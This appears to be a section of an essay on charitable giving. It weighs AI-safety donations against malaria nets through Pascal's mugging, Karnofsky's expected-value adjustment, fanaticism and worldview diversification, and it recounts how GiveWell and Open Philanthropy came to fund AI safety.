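Every multiple in the table depends on the assumed cost of reducing the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is equivalent to $10 billion for 0.01 percentage points, while the median estimate for technical safety research in the previous section was $27 million. At $27 million, all the multiples would be about 370 times as high, and the multiple for a donor who cared only about people alive today would be 150. At the $100 billion that Lewis assumed, the multiples would be a tenth of those in the table, and the same donor would do 25 times as much good by giving to nets.

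## Should a donor act on a small chance of a very large payoff?

On the previous section's figures, a donor who thinks a safe long future has only a 1% chance should still expect an AI cause to do about 40 times as much good as nets. Almost all of that expected good comes from the 1% chance. Many people who multiply chances by payoffs in ordinary life balk at doing it here, because the same reasoning seems to imply that they should give their money to a liar who promises a large enough payoff.

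### The mugger and the fundraiser

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The name plays on Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues a gentler version by Bostrom, in which a man in a dark alley promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is nearly sure the man is lying. But if he allows a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the offer is real, handing over the wallet gains him 100 happy days in expectation, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower than that, the man can promise more, since each extra zero makes the promise only slightly harder to believe.

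An appeal for an AI cause can look uncomfortably similar. The donor gives a small sum now for a payoff they will almost certainly never see. Nobody has measured the probability, and the person asking benefits from the gift. If the payoff includes benefits to future people, it can also grow without any new evidence about the charity. Raising the assumed number of future people from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ multiplies the estimated value of a gift by ten billion.

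But the only evidence for the mugger's threat is his word, whereas many people with nothing to gain from the donation think AI could cause a catastrophe. A donor who counts only people now alive can also cap the payoff at 8.3 billion lives, however large a payoff the fundraiser claims. And paying the mugger is no more likely to save anyone than refusing him, because he could just as easily be someone who punishes people for giving in to threats.

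Building on this last point, a reader of the forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests treating an argument as a Pascal's mugging if it supports the opposite action equally well. AI causes pass this test, but not by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities assumes by default that there are 25 helpful projects for every 11 harmful ones. If the harms are as large as the benefits, they cancel almost half of the good.

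*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that a mugger can make this kind of argument without claiming magical powers. He asks only for a pint of beer, and appeals to realistic facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions affect it. Buying a stranger a drink has some chance of affecting the 10⁵² lives that may be at stake, and so does buying a mosquito net. The size of the future is therefore not by itself a reason to favor AI causes, because it multiplies the value of everything else too. The donor still has to show that the AI gift is more likely than the net to change that future for the better.

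### A likely danger and an unlikely rescue

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison between AI causes and the mugger in his thought experiment. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, he writes that people who build their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of something enormous are "almost certainly doomed in practice". He worked on AI because he thought AI had a serious chance of deciding humanity's fate and the work had a serious chance of helping. If a project had only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he would look for a project with a better chance.

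A reader asked Yudkowsky whether this ruled out giving $100 to MIRI, since such a small gift could raise the chance of success only by a tiny amount. Yudkowsky answered that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar changes the probability of success very little. He said the donation would be a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working.

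There are three probabilities to distinguish. The figures below are ranges based on estimates from earlier sections. One end uses Greaves and MacAskill's price for reducing the risk, and the other uses the median price for technical safety research. Both assume that the price stays the same however much donors spend.

| Event | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe this century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 |
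| $10 billion of safety work averts it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 27 |
| A $1,000 gift averts it | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 270 million |

Everyone in the debate can accept that the odds in the bottom row are tiny. Yudkowsky's defense depends on the middle row, where it holds only for donors who accept something like the higher estimate. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, which they offer as a lower bound, even $10 billion buys exactly the odds of success that he says doom a plan.

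People act on chances as small as those in the bottom row without being accused of falling for Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance that one vote decides an election with 10 million voters at between 1 and 10 in 10 million. Suppose the chance is one in five million, and the better party's victory is worth $100 to each of 20 million residents. A vote for that party is then worth an expected $400 to the country. Pilots also rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face, and astronomers search for asteroids so large that one hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years.

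Any one bed net or vaccine dose also has only a small chance of saving a life. A $6 net in Congo has about a 1 in 690 chance of averting a death, and most vaccinated children would have survived without the vaccine. If wiping out a disease takes 500 million doses, the chance that any particular dose determines whether it is wiped out is far smaller, but people don't generally refuse a dose for that reason.

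These cases are different because there is evidence behind the number. Thousands of elections have shown how often results are close, and trials have shown what vaccines do. A commenter on the same post suggests that a tiny probability is suspicious only if it has no such evidence behind it, since it could then be wrong by many orders of magnitude. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that people mostly confuse themselves when they reason about probabilities like 1 in a billion. That is a reason to estimate what a whole field would achieve and then work out one gift's share.

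Donations for nets and for AI also differ in a way that better evidence would not change. Nets protect many people separately, so a donor who gives $100,000 for nets in Congo can expect to avert about 24 deaths and can be almost certain of averting some. Gifts to prevent an AI catastrophe all aim to prevent the same event. Even on the higher estimate, there is a 96% chance that the entire $10 billion makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and splitting the cost among more donors doesn't reduce that chance.

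### Matthews, Alexander and the invented numbers

Dylan Matthews, the critic quoted earlier as calling these probabilities "literally just made up", is a journalist who attended an effective altruism conference at Google in 2015. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he reports that people commonly answered his doubts about AI by saying that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk beats fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future.

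Matthews replied that the answer depends entirely on how small the chance is. If $1,000 to MIRI cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, but if it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves a ten-trillionth of one life. He doubted that anyone understands AI risk well enough to tell the two cases apart.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to Matthews within days in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He thought Matthews didn't grasp how small the second number was, so he described an event with about that probability. A researcher who has just won the lottery for the second time in a row is about to switch on a hostile AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper that settles on his face announces an exact tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Alexander multiplied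 rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. He thought it absurd to rate a well-meaning research grant's chance of success that low.

Alexander's argument works with the numbers that Matthews chose. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a $1,000 gift does more expected good than nets if it cuts the risk by more than about 2 × 10⁻⁵³, and it is hard to believe the effect would be smaller than that unless the gift is as likely to do harm as good. But if a donor counts only people alive today, the gift must cut the risk by about one in 40 billion to match nets. It is easy to imagine a grant with a smaller effect than that, and Alexander's story doesn't help the donor tell whether a particular grant would do enough.

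Alexander also wrote that people concerned about AI risk rarely rely on tiny chances of vast payoffs, which doesn't fit what Matthews heard at the conference. Alexander's own giving was more cautious than his argument. Less than a third of his donations went to charities that work on existential risk, and he said he couldn't justify that limit except as a way to stay sane.

Yudkowsky had already complained about skeptics inventing probabilities. In his example, Leo Szilard believed that nuclear chain reactions were possible, but Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea as a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi made the number up and would have said one percent if he had expected Rabi's reply.

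Commenters defended Fermi by arguing that nobody had yet observed whether splitting uranium releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Physicists soon settled that question by experiment. Donors to AI causes have no comparable experiment, so an invented number, high or low, can go uncorrected for decades.

A recent version of the dispute concerns the 1% at the start of this section. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so critics have to show that a safe long future is vanishingly unlikely, not just that it is unproven. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) and objects that the 1% needs its own argument. Anyone can describe a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everybody for eons, and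 most such futures must have tiny probabilities because they can't all come true. If the chance of the safe future is one in 100,000 instead of 1%, it adds only 0.04 to the multiple of 2.5 that the donor would get if the danger never passed.

Thorstad also warns against making the same move repeatedly. Under Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future, AI spending does 5,000 times as much good as the benchmark. If a donor gives one doubtful assumption a 1% chance of being true, that falls to 50 times. If the donor does the same for a second assumption, it falls to half, which is worse than nets. Their main estimate is 50 trillion times the benchmark and would still exceed it after six such discounts, so the strength of this objection depends on how large a future the donor assumes at the outset.

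Yetter-Chappell replied that he had used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works. He added that the Thorstad paper he was answering had called the evidence for a safe future inconclusive, and had not argued that the probability of one was negligible. His reply seems fair, but it doesn't give the donor a probability to use.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thought the mistake was taking rough estimates at face value. His 2011 GiveWell essay, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, illustrates the alternative with beer ratings. The site BeerAdvocate ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three real five-star reviews scores only 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88. The average is the prior, or what a reader should believe before seeing any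 reviews, and the rating moves away from it only as evidence comes in.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and now runs it, worked out the mathematics for charities. Suppose the value of possible actions follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. Someone then produces an estimate X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is e. The best guess at the true value is an average of the two, in which the more precise one counts for more:

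(m/s² + X/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Let m be 0 and s be 1, so that 1 is the value of a fairly good action. Karnofsky supposes that the error in a wild claim is about as large as the claim itself, since the truth could easily be zero or twice the stated amount. Setting e equal to X turns the formula into X/(X² + 1):

- A claim of 1 is worth 0.5.
- A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1.
- A claim of 1,000 is worth 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001.

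Under Karnofsky's formula, the more the mugger promises, the less his offer is worth. Karnofsky contrasts this with the usual practice of assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is nonsense and multiplying the promised payoff by the remaining 0.01%. This seemingly cautious method values a claim of 1,000 at 0.1, a hundred times more than his formula does, and the gap grows with the size of the claim.

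This result depends heavily on the prior being a bell curve. Under that prior, the chance that any action is truly worth 1,000 is less than one in 10²⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, so the donor had ruled it out before hearing the claim. A bell-curve prior could also have ruled out nets. If someone had based one on American safety spending, at $10 million per life saved, with a standard deviation equal to its mean, they would place nets about 2,000 standard deviations above the mean and dismiss any study that supported them.

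*Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the mugging, makes the same objection. If the skeptic's prior is low enough, the mugger can snap his fingers and make a giant silhouette appear, and the skeptic still won't believe him. Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates but thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases like these. He noted that even a log-normal curve, which has a heavier tail, doesn't quite fit health programmes, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

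A log-normal prior is still a useful correction. It applies the bell curve to orders of magnitude, so being ten times better than average is unusual but plausible. Suppose a donor thinks the median AI project does a tenth as much good per dollar as nets, and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Then about one project in six does at least as much good per dollar as nets, and one in 44 does at least ten times as much. The median estimate for technical safety research is $32 a life, about 156 times as cost-effective as the GiveWell benchmark. How much the donor should adjust that estimate depends on how far wrong such estimates usually are.

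| Typical error (one standard deviation) | Expected value as a multiple of nets |
|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | 15 |
| A factor of 100 | 3.6 |
| A factor of 1,000 | 2.3 |

The estimates collected earlier differ by a factor of up to 30 million, so a typical error of a factor of 100 or 1,000 seems more realistic than 10. With errors that large, the AI cause still does more good than nets on this prior, but less than the tenfold standard requires. On a narrower prior, where one standard deviation is a factor of about three instead of ten, a typical error of 100 means the AI cause does only 0.3 times as much good as nets.

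Karnofsky puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the formula shows why. Four independent estimates of $32 a life, each typically off by a factor of 100, would when combined typically be off by a factor of only 10, which would bring the multiple back up to 15. The existing estimates are not independent, since many rely on the same few guesses about the total risk and how much of it research can remove.

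With a log-normal prior, unlike the bell curve, a bigger claim always raises the result, though more and more slowly if the error stays the same size in orders of magnitude. Some priors have even heavier tails. If a tenfold larger payoff is more than a tenth as likely, each larger payoff adds more to the total than the one before, and the mugging works again. A prior therefore protects against mugging when probability falls faster than value rises.

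Karnofsky didn't expect donors to use the formula. He thought nobody could write down a good prior for charity, and said he trusted his intuitions more than the model meant to justify them. (His critique of the Singularity Institute the following year drew on similar doubts.)

### Accepting fanaticism, or paying to avoid it

Karnofsky's argument is about how to calculate expected value, not whether to maximize it. Even a donor who knew the exact probabilities would face the problem philosophers call fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a payoff to any certain good, as long as the payoff is large enough.

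Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the problem in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values". You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. That is clearly better, so you accept. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

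Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unattractive features. Some theories are reckless, meaning that every swap is worth making. Some are timid, meaning that at some point a slightly greater risk is not worth taking, no matter how much there is to gain. In the rest, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. These theories lead to quite different advice about donating $1,000.

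Hayden Wilkinson accepts the **reckless** option in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022). He argues that people who reject it face worse problems, such as having their choices depend on what happened in ancient civilizations or distant galaxies that they can't affect. At one chance in 270 million of saving 8.3 billion people, the $1,000 saves 31 lives in expectation, against 0.2 for nets, so Wilkinson's view favors the AI cause. At Greaves and MacAskill's price, his view favors nets, unless future people count. But someone who applies his view consistently may have to favor even more speculative causes over AI safety. If some physics research has a one in a trillion chance of making vastly more happy lives possible, it could do more expected good than AI safety, just as AI safety could do more than nets.

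A **timid** donor values each additional life saved less than the one before, so that the total value levels off. Suppose that saving n people is worth n/(n + 1,000,000). Saving one person is then worth about a millionth, and saving everyone alive is worth almost 1. At the same odds of one in 270 million, donating to nets now does over 50 times as much good as donating to the AI cause. But this donor would also rather save two million people for certain than take a 60% chance of saving all 8.3 billion, which is hard to defend.

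**Ignoring small chances.** Another form of timidity treats outcomes as impossible if their probability falls below some threshold. Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds: the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton one in 2 quadrillion. A $1,000 gift to AI safety is worthless under the first two but still counts under Monton's, even if its chance of success is only one in 100 billion.

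The usual objection to ignoring risks below a threshold is that any risk falls below it if divided into small enough parts. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Condorcet's rule would let a pedestrian ignore that risk every time, but someone who crossed this way daily for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of serious injury.

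Donors face the same problem, because thousands of them could each ignore a chance that matters when they act together. Greaves and MacAskill therefore apply the test to society as a whole. People wear seat belts to reduce a one in a million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, while they estimate that $1 billion of AI spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. Thorstad replies that the chance shrinks again once a donor multiplies it by the probability that longtermism's other assumptions are true.

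*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold in the assumptions behind expected utility theory, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the simpler answer of being certain that the mugger is lying or mistaken. That answer justifies refusing the mugger, but it doesn't settle whether to donate the $1,000, because few people can honestly claim to be certain that no AI project will ever prevent a catastrophe.

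**Wanting to make a difference.** Many donors dislike the thought that their money might achieve nothing. They lean towards nets because a $1,000 gift to an AI cause will almost certainly not decide whether a catastrophe happens. But $1,000 spent on nets at the Congolese price still has a 78% chance of averting no deaths. A donor who cares enough about certainty should give cash to a poor family instead.

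Greaves, MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Thomas argue in "On the Desire to Make a Difference" that this preference can be self-defeating when many donors share it. Suppose each of 10,000 donors can either save one person for certain or take a separate 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they save 10,000 people. If they all gamble, they save about 20,000, and almost certainly more than 10,000, although about 99% of them personally achieve nothing. The example gives less support to donations to AI causes because it relies on the gambles being separate, and donors who all try to prevent the same catastrophe succeed or fail together.

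A donor can also be averse to risk in how the world turns out, whoever is responsible for it. For a donor who counts only people alive now, this favors the AI cause, because the $1,000 might prevent the worst outcome those people could face. For a longtermist, it can count against that cause. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that a long future might contain enormous suffering as well as enormous happiness, and that a sufficiently risk-averse person who wants above all to avoid the suffering might prefer that humanity had no long future.

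## How have charity evaluators and large funders judged the case?

Long before any large foundation funded work on AI, people were asking GiveWell whether to give to the Singularity Institute, and GiveWell declined to recommend it. Most of those answers came from Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who distrusted rough estimates of expected value. A few years later he was leading Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as it became the largest funder of AI safety.

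### First doubts

Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

A reader asked how any charity for people alive today could compete with one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky accepted the comparison as worded, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that existential risk charities are the best to support. He had discussed many proposals and wasn't convinced that any improved humanity's chances more than ordinary good works do. It also bothered him that the arguments would sound equally good for any project, no matter who ran it.

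Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Open Philanthropy, answered by comparing donors with voters, who may have a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election. A donor with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would cut it by one in a billion in expectation, and Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that. But one billionth of the people alive at the time is only about seven, and $35,000 spent on nets would save as many. His comparison answers the charge of Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't show that the AI cause is the better buy unless future people count.

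Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't trouble him in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate. He had no such estimate for the Institute, only a sense that success was very unlikely.

In May 2011 Karnofsky questioned Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who had matched gifts to the Institute. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagree about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Karnofsky compared working on it then to designing Facebook before the computer existed. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where even a badly timed search for a cure is better than doing nothing.

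Dario Amodei, who was on the call, doubted that comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what people expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. Tallinn also said that the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was already doing, which mattered to a donor as much as the argument about the bomb.

### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky set out his reasons in full in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He made three objections to the institute's technical views.

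The first objection was to the Institute's goal of a "Friendly" AI, one whose aims fit with what humans want. Karnofsky imagined the Institute building an extremely powerful AI, writing a proof that its aims were safe, and having 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the proof. He thought that switching the AI on would still lead to catastrophe more than 90% of the time. Even with decades of practice, cryptographers have often proved a system secure and then found a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". The Institute would have to get it right without any experiments.

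His second objection was that a powerful AI might not need aims of its own. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver is free to ignore it. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, given the data they have. A tool then reports that action and its likely results, while an agent carries it out. He expected that programmers could separate these two steps in almost any software, so they could first build a very intelligent tool and use it to study how to make a safe agent. He argued that the Institute was promoting the more dangerous approach by encouraging people to build agents.

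Third, the Institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialized AI might change the world beyond recognition before general AI arrived, or programmers might find that making an AI intelligent also made it helpful. Karnofsky saw an over 90% chance that the idea of "Friendly" aims would turn out irrelevant or meaningless.

The first and third objections reduce the expected payoff. If each left a one in ten chance of success, and they were independent, the combined chance would be one in a hundred, and a cheap enough project could still do more expected good per dollar than bed nets. The second objection is more damaging because it could make the expected payoff negative. Karnofsky thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had one, it would increase the risk of extinction.

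He also doubted the organization. A charity that hands out nets repeats something that has worked before, but the Institute was attempting something new, so a donor had to rely on its staff's ability. The staff had written a great deal without clearly answering his objections, and had few impressive endorsements. They seemed to avoid tests of their ability, such as inventing something a business would pay for. Supporters believed the staff were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no achievements that showed it. Much of the staff's time went into blog posts and rationality training rather than AI. In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget that year.

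Many supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and pointed out that the Institute's most prominent figures rejected the argument too. He also didn't think a charity deserved support just for being the only one working on a cause. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account they could give from later. He thought the Institute should have some funding, but also that withholding money would give it a reason to improve.

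### What the Institute conceded and what it disputed

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director six months earlier, accepted most of the criticism of its past management. In comments below Karnofsky's post, he wrote that as an intern in 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had since introduced monthly progress reports, a donor database and regular checks on the bank accounts.

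A colleague said these improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying many had cost very little and came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. His answer was honest but awkward for a fundraiser, because it meant the Institute's greatest lack had not been money.

Muehlhauser defended the technical case in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. On the first objection, he agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but argued that a small chance of success was better than not trying. That is a good answer unless a safer approach exists, so the dispute turned to whether tools would be safer than agents. Muehlhauser argued that people would build agents because agents are more powerful. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He added that tools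 would have hidden dangers too, and that either approach would need experts who could tell what a design would do.

He also denied that the case depended on one unlikely scenario. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds, none of which requires a sudden intelligence explosion. He said a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and gifted mathematicians, so the Institute had first tried to use blog posts to build an audience that might provide both.

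Karnofsky was not persuaded. He replied that the more broadly the Institute described its mission, the more evidence donors should demand of its ability. Donors can check whether an organization has produced a promised mathematical theory, but almost anything can count as progress towards "reducing AI risk". He also compared the Institute with every charity that asks for money, while Muehlhauser compared it with other groups working on AI. And even if tools were no safer, Karnofsky thought someone might find another approach that was safer.

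Muehlhauser's point about incentives has held up well. AI companies now build agents because customers want tasks done for them. But the companies made those agents by training them on huge amounts of data and feedback, without first proving that the agents' aims were safe. Karnofsky was therefore right to doubt that AI would arrive in the form the Institute was preparing for.

### How the skeptic became a funder

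Karnofsky became more concerned about catastrophes before he accepted the case for AI. In a conversation recorded in January 2014, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) debated whether donors should single out risks of extinction. Karnofsky thought any disaster of unprecedented size might knock humanity permanently off course, so he saw little need to treat extinction risks separately. Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90% chance of knocking humanity permanently off course is 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance.

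By then Karnofsky was losing confidence in one of his main reasons for doubt, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that if they ignored the Institute, they probably had strong arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular counterargument.

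The reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky more. He had skimmed it before publication, thought its message was much like the Institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that matching an AI's aims to human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the book's critics unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers among them used his own argument about tools. After a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015, he concluded that the hidden counterarguments did not exist and that no established field had real expertise on the question.

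He had also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. His idea of a safe tool had relied on people being able to check its answers, but deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached them.

In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell said it had searched fairly extensively for good arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and had found the arguments largely unconvincing. It also found little money in the field. The Institute, by then called MIRI, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research grants. Karnofsky worried for a time that Musk's gift and the new publicity meant the cause was no longer neglected, but Open Philanthropy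 decided to add money to the same grant programme.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky made the subject a major priority for Open Philanthropy, judging it extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. A companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Open Philanthropy's AI grants then grew quickly, and in 2017 they included a large one to OpenAI.

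In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky explained what he thought he had got wrong. He wrote that, besides misreading the experts' silence, he had been too pessimistic about any project that people could not improve through repeated trial and error. He had found many cases in the history of philanthropy where people achieved a great deal mainly by thinking ahead. He had also been too suspicious of simple arguments with strange conclusions, and now thought they deserved attention until someone found a flaw. He still preferred projects with good feedback, other things being equal, and wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

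He changed his estimate of how serious the danger was and how few people were working on it, but he did not say that a tiny chance of success would have been enough after all. MIRI had also improved its operations since 2012. His reversal is therefore better evidence that the problem deserved attention than that any particular gift would do ten times as much good as nets. The judgment also did not come from outsiders, since by 2015 Amodei was one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers and Muehlhauser was a research analyst at GiveWell.

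### Splitting money between moral outlooks

Open Philanthropy kept paying for nets after it took up AI. Karnofsky gave the reasons in a December 2016 essay, "Worldview Diversification". He used "worldview" to mean a set of values and beliefs that leads a donor to favor some causes over others, such as the belief that future generations matter as much as people alive today. A funder that diversifies puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the cause with the highest estimate.

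Suppose a funder has $100 million and finds two outlooks equally plausible. Under the first, only people alive now matter, which supports funding bed nets. Under the second, future generations matter, which supports funding AI safety. For simplicity, each cause has value under only one outlook. The best projects in each field get money first, so the second $50 million spent on a cause does a quarter as much good as the first. The table scores each result out of 100 under each outlook, where 100 is the good done by spending all the money on the cause that outlook supports.

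| Spending | Score for the present-focused outlook | Score for the future-focused outlook |
|---|---|---|
| All on nets | 100 | 0 |
| All on AI safety | 0 | 100 |
| Half on each | 80 | 80 |

If a coin toss decided which outlook controlled the money, each would have an expected score of 50. Advocates of both would therefore do better to agree beforehand to split the money. One of Karnofsky's arguments is similar. He also thought that working in several fields would leave Open Philanthropy better prepared if its views changed and help it appeal to more donors.

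However, equal scores represent very different numbers of lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future's size, a score of 100 means 100 million lives for AI safety and 20,000 for nets. Splitting the money gives up 20 million future lives to save 16,000 people now. Even a funder who thought the future-focused outlook had only a 1% chance of being right would lose 200,000 lives in expectation by splitting, so a funder who simply maximizes expected value would never do it.

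Diversification only makes sense if you reject that sum, perhaps because value isn't measured in the same units under the two outlooks, or because funders shouldn't always favor an outlook just because its numbers are largest. Critics can fairly reply that if future people do matter, the larger number means a larger loss.

Small donors have less reason to split. A gift of $1,000 doesn't use up the best projects in either field, so splitting it evenly gives each outlook $500, which is also the average amount each would get if a coin toss decided where the whole gift went. The economist Steven Landsburg argued against splitting in general in *Slate* in 1997, saying that if one charity is the best place for a donor's first $100, it is almost certainly the best place for the next $100 too, because the first gift barely reduces the need. Investors diversify to protect themselves, a reason that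 doesn't apply to donors, who are supposed to be protecting other people.

One reply is that small donors together face the same diminishing returns as the large funder. If 100,000 people each give $1,000 to the same cause, they have spent $100 million. Each of them therefore has a reason to check what others have already funded, but could still give the whole $1,000 to whichever cause is short of money.

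Another reason to split is fairness. Someone torn between two outlooks may feel that each deserves a share, however small the budget. Tossing a coin to decide which gets all the money would be just as fair, but many people would find that harder to live with. Splitting may also help a donor keep giving for decades, much as Scott Alexander capped his gifts to existential risk work to stay sane. These reasons seem sensible, but they don't show that splitting this year's $1,000 would do more good.

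### Coefficient Giving's two billions

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, writes that it tries to equalize the good done by the last dollar within each cause and sometimes across causes, but faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Berger ran the health side for years and was at first skeptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

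In that letter, from March 2026, Berger warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically during the year, but they did. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone and expects the total for 2026 to exceed $1 billion.

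GiveWell's share rose even faster. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). By comparison, GiveWell's grants from all donors totaled $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion as a one-off surge. It expects Good Ventures and others to give much more to global health in future, and it wants to save lives now while doing so is cheaper. It also thinks AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that poor countries need less aid later. Finally, it wanted the last dollar it gives through GiveWell to do about as much good as the last dollar of its other health grants. It had just lowered its minimum for those other grants to roughly 4.5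 times GiveWell's cash yardstick, while GiveWell's minimum was still 6 times.

This reasoning compares health grants with each other, so it doesn't show how Coefficient Giving rates nets against AI safety, but figures from earlier sections allow a rough comparison. At GiveWell's minimum cost-effectiveness, averting a death costs about $11,000, so $1 billion averts about 90,000 deaths. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the cost of reducing AI risk, the same sum saves 83,000 people now alive. A funder who accepted both figures and counted only living people would have little reason to prefer either cause. If the funder also counted future people, they would have no reason to give GiveWell anything, unless they wanted to diversify or ran out of good AI projects.

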